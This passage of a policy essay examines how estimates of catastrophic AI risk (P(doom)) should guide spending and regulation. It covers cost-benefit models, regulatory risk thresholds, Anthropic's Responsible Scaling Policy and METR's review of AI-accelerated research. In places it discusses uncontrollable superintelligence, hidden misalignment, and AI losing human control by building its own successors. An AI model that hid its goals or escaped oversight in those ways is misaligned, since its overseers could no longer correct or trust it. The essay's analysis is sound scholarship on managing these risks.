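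A government that declines to restrict AI is implicitly estimating that the risk is too small to justify restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit freedom, so they needn't examine possible underestimates of the risk as closely as overestimates. This political principle can settle what to do when the evidence is poor, but it can't support their separate claim that restrictions would make things worse, because that claim is also a prediction about the same unprecedented technology.

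### From probabilities to resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor developed their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did, and to remain under human control. They call a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. They argue that nuclear war is different because its probability reflects how unpredictable events are, and more observation probably won't settle it.

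The distinction is a good reason to fund research, but not necessarily to delay other action. Astronomers had years to observe YR4 before 2032, but nobody knows whether AI researchers will have an answer before a company builds the system in question.

Because people disagree about both values and facts, Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that remain useful, or at least harmless, if the key assumptions behind them prove wrong. They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from shocks and recover from them. Reporting rules for accidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government would help whatever AI turns out to be. They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which means restricting powerful AI to a small number of actors.

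Some of their proposals fail their own test. They admit that encouraging competition and the open release of models would help if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course. That advice makes sense only for someone who thinks an uncontrollable superintelligence is unlikely, so it depends on the kind of estimate they distrust.

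Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, prompted them to return to the subject. The journalist accepted their view of AI's effect on jobs so far, but thought its unpredictable dangers might justify extraordinary regulation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor answered in May 2026 that a measure is more extraordinary the more it

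- acts on expected harm instead of demonstrated harm,
- restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, and
- bypasses the normal democratic process.

By this standard, voluntary safety tests before release are a mild measure, and compulsory licences for models would be a severe one. They also argue that nonproliferation would gain little time, because freely downloadable models are only months behind the best. They would rather spend the money on defending hospitals and power grids against hackers and on screening orders for synthetic DNA. They concede that the US government is bad at such patient work, which makes a quick presidential order look attractive.

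Resilience works best against disasters that people survive and learn from. It offers much less protection if people don't survive the first serious failure, as Soares and Yudkowsky expect. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes the assumptions that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict limits hold back the speed of AI progress, and that people can manage the risk by controlling AI without aligning it, among other assumptions behind the case for resilience.

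### RAND's middle position

In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) take forecasts seriously but do not rely on their exact values. They rate growth in computing power and investment as fairly robust signals, and predictions of a specific year for AGI as weak ones. Language models did most of the drafting, while the human authors directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text.

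Sarma and colleagues want governments to use forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for. Military planners look for situations that are plausible, would have serious consequences and lack adequate preparation. They don't wait for agreement on the probability of a war over Taiwan before planning for one. Agencies could likewise plan for AGI arriving within a few years without first agreeing on how likely that is.

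They also point out that an official who is told an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether any action would change that chance. Suppose two threats each have a 20% chance, and a $1 billion programme would cut the first to 10% but not affect the second. The forecasts are the same, but only the first threat is a reason to fund the programme. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay added that astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid by assuming nobody tries to deflect it, but there is no such starting point for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. Someone who estimates a 10% risk from AI may already be assuming a lot of safety work, in which case the estimate can't show how much that work reduces the risk. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional forecasts, such as how AI would develop under different investment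 or diplomatic policies.

Their other main tool is a set of triggers, signs that should make a government reconsider its plans. Examples are AI that can complete, without help, software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. For dangerous abilities such as designing pathogens, they propose that governments respond once a system demonstrates the ability, before it is released. Help for workers could wait until job losses are measurable, but the funding and training programmes would have to be ready by then.

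Sarma and colleagues warn against making the response automatic. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, and no single result changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, and people argue about what they mean once AI crosses them. For example, METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving twice as fast as before, but the trigger is based on the share of research that AI does, which is different from the speed of progress. A trigger that only starts a review avoids foolish automatic reactions, but it also lets officials explain the warning away.

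*Radical Optionality* notes that waiting has its own risks, though governments may be tempted to delay because experts disagree. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of their proposed preparations won't be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right.

### Three policies and three futures

Sarma and colleagues favour policies that do reasonably well across many futures. Robust decision-making is a procedure for finding such policies under deep uncertainty. Analysts test a few candidate policies against many futures, often thousands of simulated ones. They look for the conditions in which each policy fails, change the policy to fix the failure and test it again. The final policy may not be the best one for any single future.

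The invented scores below run from 0 for a disaster to 100 for the best possible result. The last column shows the largest gap, in any one future, between each policy's score and the best score for that future.

| Policy | Slow progress | Rapid progress, AI easy to control | Rapid progress, AI hard to control | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 80 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Better defences and monitoring | 75 | 90 | 30 | 20 |
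| Strict licensing | 50 | 60 | 50 | 40 |

Defences and monitoring never score highest, but they are never more than 20 points behind the best option, so a planner who wants to avoid large regrets would choose them. A planner who cares only about the worst case would choose licensing, because its lowest score is 50.

The result depends on which futures are in the table, even though nobody has put a probability on any of them. Without the third future, taking no new measures is best in both remaining futures. Suppose somebody keeps the third and adds a fourth, in which AI overwhelms ordinary defences, so that licensing scores 50 and the other policies score 0. The largest shortfall for defences is then 50, while the largest for licensing is 40, the lowest of any policy. A critic of licensing could then put it last by adding a fifth future, in which licensing drives research to countries with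 no safeguards and scores 0 while the other policies score 60.

Planners can't include every imaginable future, because every policy fails in some of them. They leave out alien invasions because they judge them too unlikely, and they have to make the same kind of judgment about an AI that nobody can control. The word "plausible" in RAND's advice also involves such a judgment.

Imprecise probabilities offer a compromise for people who can say roughly how likely a future is but don't trust a single number. A planner might say only that the chance of the third future is between 5% and 40%, and treat the other two futures as equally likely. With the scores in the table, taking no new measures has the best average if that chance is below 20%, defences if it is between 20% and about 58%, and licensing if it is higher. The planner's range rules out licensing but doesn't decide between the other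 two policies. A cautious planner would compare their averages at the least favourable point in the range, which is 40% for both. There, taking no new measures averages 54 and defences average 61.5, so the planner would choose defences.

A range of 0% to 100% would have ruled out nothing. To get any guidance from the method, the planner has to defend the 5% and the 40%, and the critics can ask where each number comes from.

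## How much action a given probability would justify

A planner who accepts a forecast of 10% still can't tell from that number how much to spend. An action is worthwhile if it does more good than it costs:

net benefit = (risk without the action − risk with it) × value of what would be lost − cost

The risk matters only through the difference in brackets. A law that cuts a 10% risk to 9.9% is worth as much as one that cuts a 0.1% risk to zero. Someone unsure of either risk can use its average, as the owner of the badly wired house can. The cost includes money and any benefits that the action delays.

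### $100,000 a person

The economist Charles Jones applied this rule to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the value of a statistical life, which American government agencies put at roughly $10 million. This figure measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

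At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million, or $100,000 a person. That is more than a year of American GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over 10 to 20 years, it comes to $5,000 to $10,000 a year. But it is worth paying that much only if the money removes the whole risk. The calculation also stops making sense for large risks, since avoiding a 10% risk would be worth $1 million a person, which few people have.

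Jones compares AI with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. Americans cut back their economic activity in response, at a cost of nearly 4% of GDP. He concedes that nobody has shown 4% was the right amount.

### How well the money works

Jones's model adds an assumption about what spending achieves. Some of the risk is unavoidable, and each further year's worth of GDP removes a fixed share of the rest. In the baseline, the risk over the next ten years is 1%, half of it is removable, and a year's GDP removes half of what is removable:

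remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^(years of GDP spent)

The model then solves for the level of spending at which the last dollar does as much good as a dollar of ordinary consumption. In the baseline case, that level is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP in total, which leaves a risk of 0.67%.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
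|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

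Very effective spending can lower the best budget, because less money is needed. Jones had no data on effectiveness, so he also ran 10 million simulations with widely varying inputs. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. With the other baseline inputs unchanged, a starting risk of 0.1% also makes the best budget zero.

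These budgets look too high by Jones's own opening calculation. For someone who consumes $56,000 a year, the American average he uses, spending 15.8% for ten years comes to about $88,000. That spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The March 2025 version of the model appears to count ten years of the spending's effect on risk but only one year of lost consumption. Counting all ten years of lost consumption reduces the best baseline budget to zero. The best budget is then 15.8% if the starting risk is 10%, and 8.3% if it is 5%.

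So Jones's case for very large budgets holds for someone with a P(doom) of 10%, if his guesses about effectiveness are right. Someone at 1% needs cheaper ways to reduce the risk, and these may exist. Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.99% would be worth $1,000 to each American, or about $340 billion in total.

### What regulators accept from planes and reactors

Another way to judge a risk is to compare it with risks that society already tolerates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. According to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), American regulators require catastrophic failures to happen less than once per billion flight hours. An aircraft that met this standard would have less than a 0.01% chance of such a failure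 in ten years of continuous flight.

Nuclear risk limits are easier to compare with P(doom) because they apply per year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites two British figures, an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year and a target of 1 in a million a year. The table spreads three estimates of the probability of extinction from AI evenly over the years they cover.

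| Estimate | Risk per year | Compared with 1 in 10,000 | Compared with 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 10% within ten years (he says "over 10%") | 1 in 95 | 100 times as high | 10,000 times as high |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament, 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | 4 times as high | 400 times as high |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | Half as high | 50 times as high |

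Even the superforecasters' median, which people often cite as reassuring, misses the stricter target by a wide margin.

The comparison is unfair to AI in some ways. Regulators can check a reactor design against measured failure rates of pumps and valves, whereas P(doom) is a credence that might fall tenfold with better evidence. The limits also apply to one plant or aircraft, while P(doom) covers a whole technology. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a post collecting safety standards from many industries, lists an American limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor's core. A hundred reactors that only just met it would have a 1% chance of at least one such accident each year. Regulators also chose limits that industry could meet at a bearable cost. Passengers can fly in another aircraft if one design fails, but no safer superintelligence is available to use instead.

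In another way, the comparison is too lenient on AI, because society recovers from a plane crash or a meltdown but wouldn't recover from extinction. In one well-known case, Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly set a limit on the acceptable risk of extinction. In *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, AI Impacts quotes the writer Pearl Buck's account of a conversation with Compton and infers that he probably accepted a three-in-a-million chance that a nuclear explosion would destroy the world. The physicist Hans Bethe later denied that there had ever been such a probability, saying that ignition was "simply impossible".

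Koessler and colleagues consider setting similar limits for AI. Companies more often use capability thresholds, which describe what an AI must be able to do before it counts as too dangerous. A risk threshold would state, for example, how far an AI system may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. It directly addresses what people care about, but nobody can yet measure such a chance reliably. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* suggests describing the harm in a scenario and setting a maximum probability for it until better measurements exist. Someone would still have to choose the maximum, and *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found it unclear which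 thresholds would be appropriate.

### Lives that AI could save

A fixed limit leaves out the benefits of the risky activity. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, an earlier paper, Jones asked what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, a 1-in-3 chance of extinction can be worth taking. If extra consumption soon adds almost nothing, as with a fourth television, the highest acceptable risk drops to 2% or less, according to slides by Jones (2025). But even a cautious person might accept 25% if AI also halved death rates, because people care about their total risk of dying, including from diseases such as cancer.

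Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find the same sensitivity. Suppose AI would raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and people discount the future by 3% a year. The table gives the highest risk of immediate extinction that a planner acting for everyone would accept. (The paper's text prints the middle figure as 0.0028%, but its own calculations give 0.28%.)

| Aversion to risk | Highest acceptable risk |
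|---|---|
| 1 (every doubling of consumption is worth the same) | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Someone with a P(doom) of 10% would build the AI in the first case and refuse in the other two. Economists estimate this aversion from ordinary choices about money, and Growiec and Prettner warn that the estimates may not describe how people feel about extinction.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because 170,000 people die every day without it. He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by stopping ageing. Launching it then increases life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, or if the risk is below 97%. If it adds only 20 years, the break-even risk is 33%.

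These figures compare launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting, the best delay depends on how fast safety research progresses. His simplest model has a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year. If the risk is 10% and research removes a tenth of it each year, waiting a year lowers the risk by one percentage point while 2.5% of people die, so launching immediately is best in this model. If research removes half of the risk each year, the best delay is about 19 months.

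The constant death rate overstates how many people would die during a short wait. At 170,000 deaths a day, only about 0.8% of people die each year, because most people are far from old age. At that rate, a one-year wait that lowers the risk by one percentage point would be worth it even on Bostrom's terms.

Commenters on Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that his calculation includes only the length and quality of existing people's lives, although many people also want their children to have good lives and humanity to continue. Bostrom answered that he was working out what one moral view implies and didn't endorse it as the whole truth. Other commenters pointed to medical research on ageing, which could save many of the same lives without superintelligence. If that research succeeded, fewer people would die because of a delay in AI.

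### Delays that add risk, and delays that teach

An action meant to reduce AI risk can also increase it. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) separates the danger of each advance in AI from the danger of each month spent with AI at a given level. Slowing down doesn't change the first and increases the second, unless safety researchers use the extra months well. If the advances carry a total risk of 5% and each month adds 0.2 percentage points, stretching the work from 18 months to 30 adds about 2.4 points. The delay helps only if safety research removes more risk than that.

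Gan also models shifting computing power from paying customers to safety research, which allows more research without slowing progress. In the model, if those customers give up 11.5% of the AI services they would have received during the dangerous period, the probability of catastrophe falls from an assumed 25% to 14%, or from an assumed 75% to 51%.

Waiting is most useful when it provides evidence before an irreversible choice. Someone who would launch an AI today at an average risk of 10% might still gain by waiting a year if tests could show whether the true risk is 1% or 19%, because they could then launch only if it is 1%.

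This argument depends on where the evidence comes from. Gan describes one study in which society learns about a technology's dangers as time passes, which favours slow adoption, and another in which people learn by using the technology, which generally favours faster adoption. Soares and Carlsmith had much the same disagreement over whether lessons from controllable systems apply to uncontrollable ones.

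### Future generations and Pascal's mugging

Counting future generations greatly increases the stakes. In Jones's model, including just one future generation nearly doubles the best budget. Someone who counts every person who might ever live could accept a delay of centuries to lower the risk by one percentage point. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments can't adopt this reasoning because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

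Very large stakes also lead to a problem called Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward is a reason to believe in God. In Yudkowsky's version, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. If the victim thinks there is a one in 10²⁰ chance that the threat is real, and the mugger says he will kill 10³⁰ people, the expected loss is 10 billion lives. Someone who simply multiplies probabilities by stakes has to pay, because the mugger can always name a bigger number.

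Jones's calculation doesn't work this way, though critics sometimes say that worries about AI do. It counts only living people, so the stakes are fixed and the amount worth paying shrinks along with the probability. At $10 million per life, it is worth paying $100,000 a person to remove a 1% risk of death, $10 for a one-in-a-million risk, and one cent for a one-in-a-billion risk.

The objection does apply to someone who has no evidence for a one-in-a-billion risk but multiplies it by 10¹⁶ future people. The result is 10 million expected lives, a figure whose size comes almost entirely from a guess about how many people will ever live. People don't agree on how small a probability must be before such reasoning becomes unreasonable. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring chances smaller than 1 in 10,000. All three estimates in the table above exceed that threshold for the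 whole period they cover. But a passenger who applied the threshold to each flight would ignore the risk of a crash, while airlines can't ignore it because they operate millions of flights.

A single person's effect on the risk can be tiny even if the risk is 10%. Suppose $10 billion of research would lower the risk by one percentage point, and each dollar helps equally. A donor who gives $1,000 then lowers it by one in a billion. With 8 billion people alive, that is still eight expected lives saved, without counting anyone in the future. The weak point is the assumption about what $10 billion would achieve, and the donor should check it before worrying that the argument is a Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of a huge payoff seems to justify almost anything.

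### Three policies from one estimate

Suppose Dana, Emil and Farah all put the risk of extinction from AI at 10%. They are considering a four-year pause, a research programme, and a policy that would speed up AI by four years. The invented figures below show each policy's net benefit. One point stands for a 1% chance that everyone dies, or the certain death of 1% of people.

| | Four-year pause | Research programme | Four years faster |
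|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 5 − 0.5 = +4.5 | 1 − 0.1 = +0.9 | 0.5 − 4 = −3.5 |
| Emil | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 3 − 0.1 = +2.9 | 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 |
| Farah | 1 − 3 = −2 | 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 | 3 − 1 = +2 |

About 3% of the world's population dies in four years. Farah thinks advanced AI would prevent nearly all of those deaths, Emil thinks half, and Dana thinks a sixth. By their estimates, a four-year pause would therefore fail to prevent the deaths of about 3%, 1.5% and 0.5% of the population, respectively. Dana expects a pause to halve the risk from AI by giving researchers time. Emil thinks other countries would ignore a pause, and has more faith in a research programme. The programme costs $10,000 a person, which is equivalent to losing 0.1% of the population if each life is valued at $10 million. Farah thinks researchers can learn little about advanced AI until somebody builds it.

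Emil and Farah might still disagree if new evidence showed that the risk is 20%. If every effect on the risk doubled as well, Emil would start to see some value in a pause but would still prefer research, and Farah would still prefer faster development, by 3 points to 2.

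## What companies and governments have done with the estimates

Anthropic has taken a position similar to that of Emil, an imaginary person who expects a pause to fail because others would ignore it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of an AI disaster as high as 25%. The company has also published rules for what it would do as its AI became more dangerous, so people can compare its actions with what it said it would do.

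### What Amodei's number covers

In July 2023 Amodei told Fortune (2023) that things would probably go really well, but he put the risk of them going wrong at "maybe 10% or 20%". The range people usually quote, 10% to 25%, comes from a podcast he did with the investor Logan Bartlett that October. It was Amodei's probability that something would go catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, whether because AI malfunctioned, people or states misused it, or it provoked conflicts. He gave no end date and did not limit the estimate to extinction.

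At a conference in September 2025, an interviewer asked Amodei for his P(doom). He said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Axios explained P(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's words could include lesser disasters. He also gave a 75% chance that things go "really, really well", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*. Taken literally, the two figures leave no room for a mediocre future, so he probably meant a rough split between good and bad. Axios was still quoting the 25% a year later.

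Even spread evenly over a century, 25% is about 1 in 350 a year, far above the limits that regulators set for nuclear reactors.

### From a promise to pause to a published plan

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, used capability thresholds. If a model could do certain dangerous things, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place. Anthropic's rules never depended on Amodei's estimate. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* likewise describes a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place in time.

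Anthropic's policy affected what the company built. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, including programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers. Anthropic (2026) says it developed these filters to comply with the policy, at a reasonable cost.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic gave three main reasons:

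- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove that they were dangerous. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. RAND had described the security needed to keep out the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

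Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The new policy therefore has two lists, one of things Anthropic plans to do whatever happens and a more demanding one that it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic's policy still includes some promises to delay. The company says it will delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it is safe and Anthropic can't match them. Neither promise covers the situation the company thinks likely, in which several developers are close in capability and some are less careful. In an April update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever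 it thinks this appropriate. But it would have that freedom without any policy, and the old promise mattered because it limited that freedom.

Semafor reports that one Anthropic executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders thought the company had broken its word, and that some concluded that safety commitments from AI companies are worthless. Anthropic's argument about competitors may be correct, but the company could have made it in 2023. Anthropic says it knew then that it might be unable to meet the later requirements alone. It hoped that governments would be cooperating by the time it reached those requirements, but a promise to pause is most useful if they are not.

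Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Webull reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", partly because of what models had done in cybersecurity tests. The "low" rating is compatible with Amodei's 25%, because the report covers existing models and he was talking about the whole future of AI.

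Probabilities expressed in words are hard to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its case from a chain of claims, much as Carlsmith did, but uses words where he used percentages. One claim is that hidden, severe misalignment across all situations is "very unlikely", and another is that the harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader who accepts every claim could take these phrases to mean 5% and a 60% chance of preventing the harm, which leaves a 2% risk. Another could take them to mean 1% and 80%, which leaves 0.2%.

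### A threshold met on expectation

One threshold in the policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In version 3.0, it was the point at which a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic specified in April that it meant progress in AI's overall capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. Suppose half of progress comes from researchers and half from extra computing power. If AI doubles what the researchers achieve, overall progress is 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 times as fast, which is less than the doubling the threshold requires.

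The July 2026 version changed the test again. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic now meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI's own work is a plausible cause. Anthropic can therefore meet the threshold based on a forecast, before anyone observes the faster progress.

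The table draws on *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Statement about the speed-up at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| August, public Risk Report | AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August, private version | Best estimate just under 2, though more than 2 "seems plausible" |
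| Around late September, report on Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| 2 November, amended share prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November, METR's assessment | About 2 |
| 9 November, report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model hasn't met the threshold, but the assessment "is uncertain" |
| 10 November, second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold, based on expectation |

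In the last of these, Anthropic wrote that it had relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that this doesn't contradict the previous day's statement, which was about a single model.

METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on their assessment, using internal data on released and unreleased models and interviews with about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that their estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. The researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up on messier work could be smaller.

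METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. Publishing a method for speeding up AI could indeed increase the risk METR was studying, but without that evidence, governments and rival developers have to take the central finding largely on trust.

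METR had already disagreed with Anthropic twice. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on AI research in the company's February Risk Report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had crossed it. A statement about expectations let the company accept the threshold without settling whether its models had already crossed it.

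Acting on expectation has a clear advantage, because safeguards take time to build. Most of RAND's proposed triggers for governments, by contrast, require a demonstrated ability. But "expect" is vague, because it covers both a 55% and a 95% credence that progress will double next year.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic's plan for this threshold had five main parts:

- ambitious research on protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers,
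- complete records of important AI development, which AI would search for threats from people or from other AI,
- systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and goals,
- internal attacks on its own safeguards that find more weaknesses than outside volunteers do,
- Risk Reports with at least one external review.

None of these measures is a pause. Anthropic had launched the security research by April, and METR had reviewed part of the August report before the November announcement. Anthropic's recommendation for the whole industry is much stricter. Under it, a developer that reaches the same threshold should make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, and that no user, thief or insider could cause one with them. Anthropic says it can't promise this alone. Reaching the threshold therefore committed the company to more monitoring and disclosure, but not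 to proving that its AI was safe before going further.

This may have made the announcement easier. A company that had to stop training at the threshold would have had a strong reason to find that it hadn't reached the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects AI companies to change or ignore a threshold if crossing it seems harmless, and to act as if they had crossed one if a model is obviously risky. If so, the thresholds add little to the company's judgment at the time.

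### Why Anthropic keeps building

Anthropic is using AI to speed up its research, and its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* warned that AI which builds its own successors could increase the risk of losing control. The essay reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. It argued that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, but said this would be difficult because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo and whoever cheats during a pause may take the lead. According to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, critics saw the essay as marketing, or as an attempt to get regulators to hold back competitors.

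In September Amodei went further and called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) note that he wrote this while METR was finding that his company had sped up. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the share prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. In his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to get AI to improve itself, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

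Amodei has two reasons for building AI despite the risk. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, he told an audience there that Anthropic's founders believed the technology would be enormously important and that somebody "really needed to do a good job of building it". He also expects great benefits. Fortune (2025) described an interview that year in which he traced his urgency about AI to his father's death and said he gets very angry when people call him a doomer.

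The second reason could justify taking a substantial risk, as it does for Farah, though the people exposed to the risk haven't agreed to it. The first reason depends on what would happen without Anthropic. Its presence helps if other companies would otherwise build the same AI at the same time with less care. But it could do harm, even though Anthropic is more careful than they are, if its models and money make them go faster. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, and the company has a strong interest in concluding that its presence helps.

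### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In 2023 the heads of all three companies signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sam Altman of OpenAI had written in 2015, before he co-founded the company, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has declined to give a P(doom), saying only that it is above zero and probably not negligible.

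The three companies have acted much alike, although one chief executive has put the risk at 25% and another has refused to give a number. Anthropic says that both rivals adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Semafor reports that Hassabis, like Amodei, has suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

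In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling superintelligence. It dissolved the team less than a year later, after both of the team's leaders had resigned.

### Safety budgets and computing bills

Figures for spending on AI development are easy to find. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had committed to buying $895.4 billion of computing power. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate, although the company expects to grow and will pay over many years.

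Safety spending is much harder to measure. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell, and security protects the public as well as the company's secrets, so an accountant could reasonably count all of this work as safety spending or none of it. Government budgets are clearer but small. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the best-funded public bodies that test AI, had about £66 million a year in 2025, less than a hundredth of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter of 2026.

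These sums don't show how much should be spent. At a 10% risk, the corrected version of Jones's model implies that the United States should spend more than $4 trillion a year. Nobody spends close to that, but researchers might not be able to use so much. For a more modest comparison, moving 1% of Anthropic's computing commitments to safety research would provide about $9 billion, more than 100 times the British institute's 2025 budget.

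### A vice president who read *AI 2027*

Vice President JD Vance has read *AI 2027*. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the work of Kokotajlo, an earlier guest on Douthat's podcast, and that he worried about the issues it raised. When Douthat asked whether the United States might pause if AI got out of control, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause.

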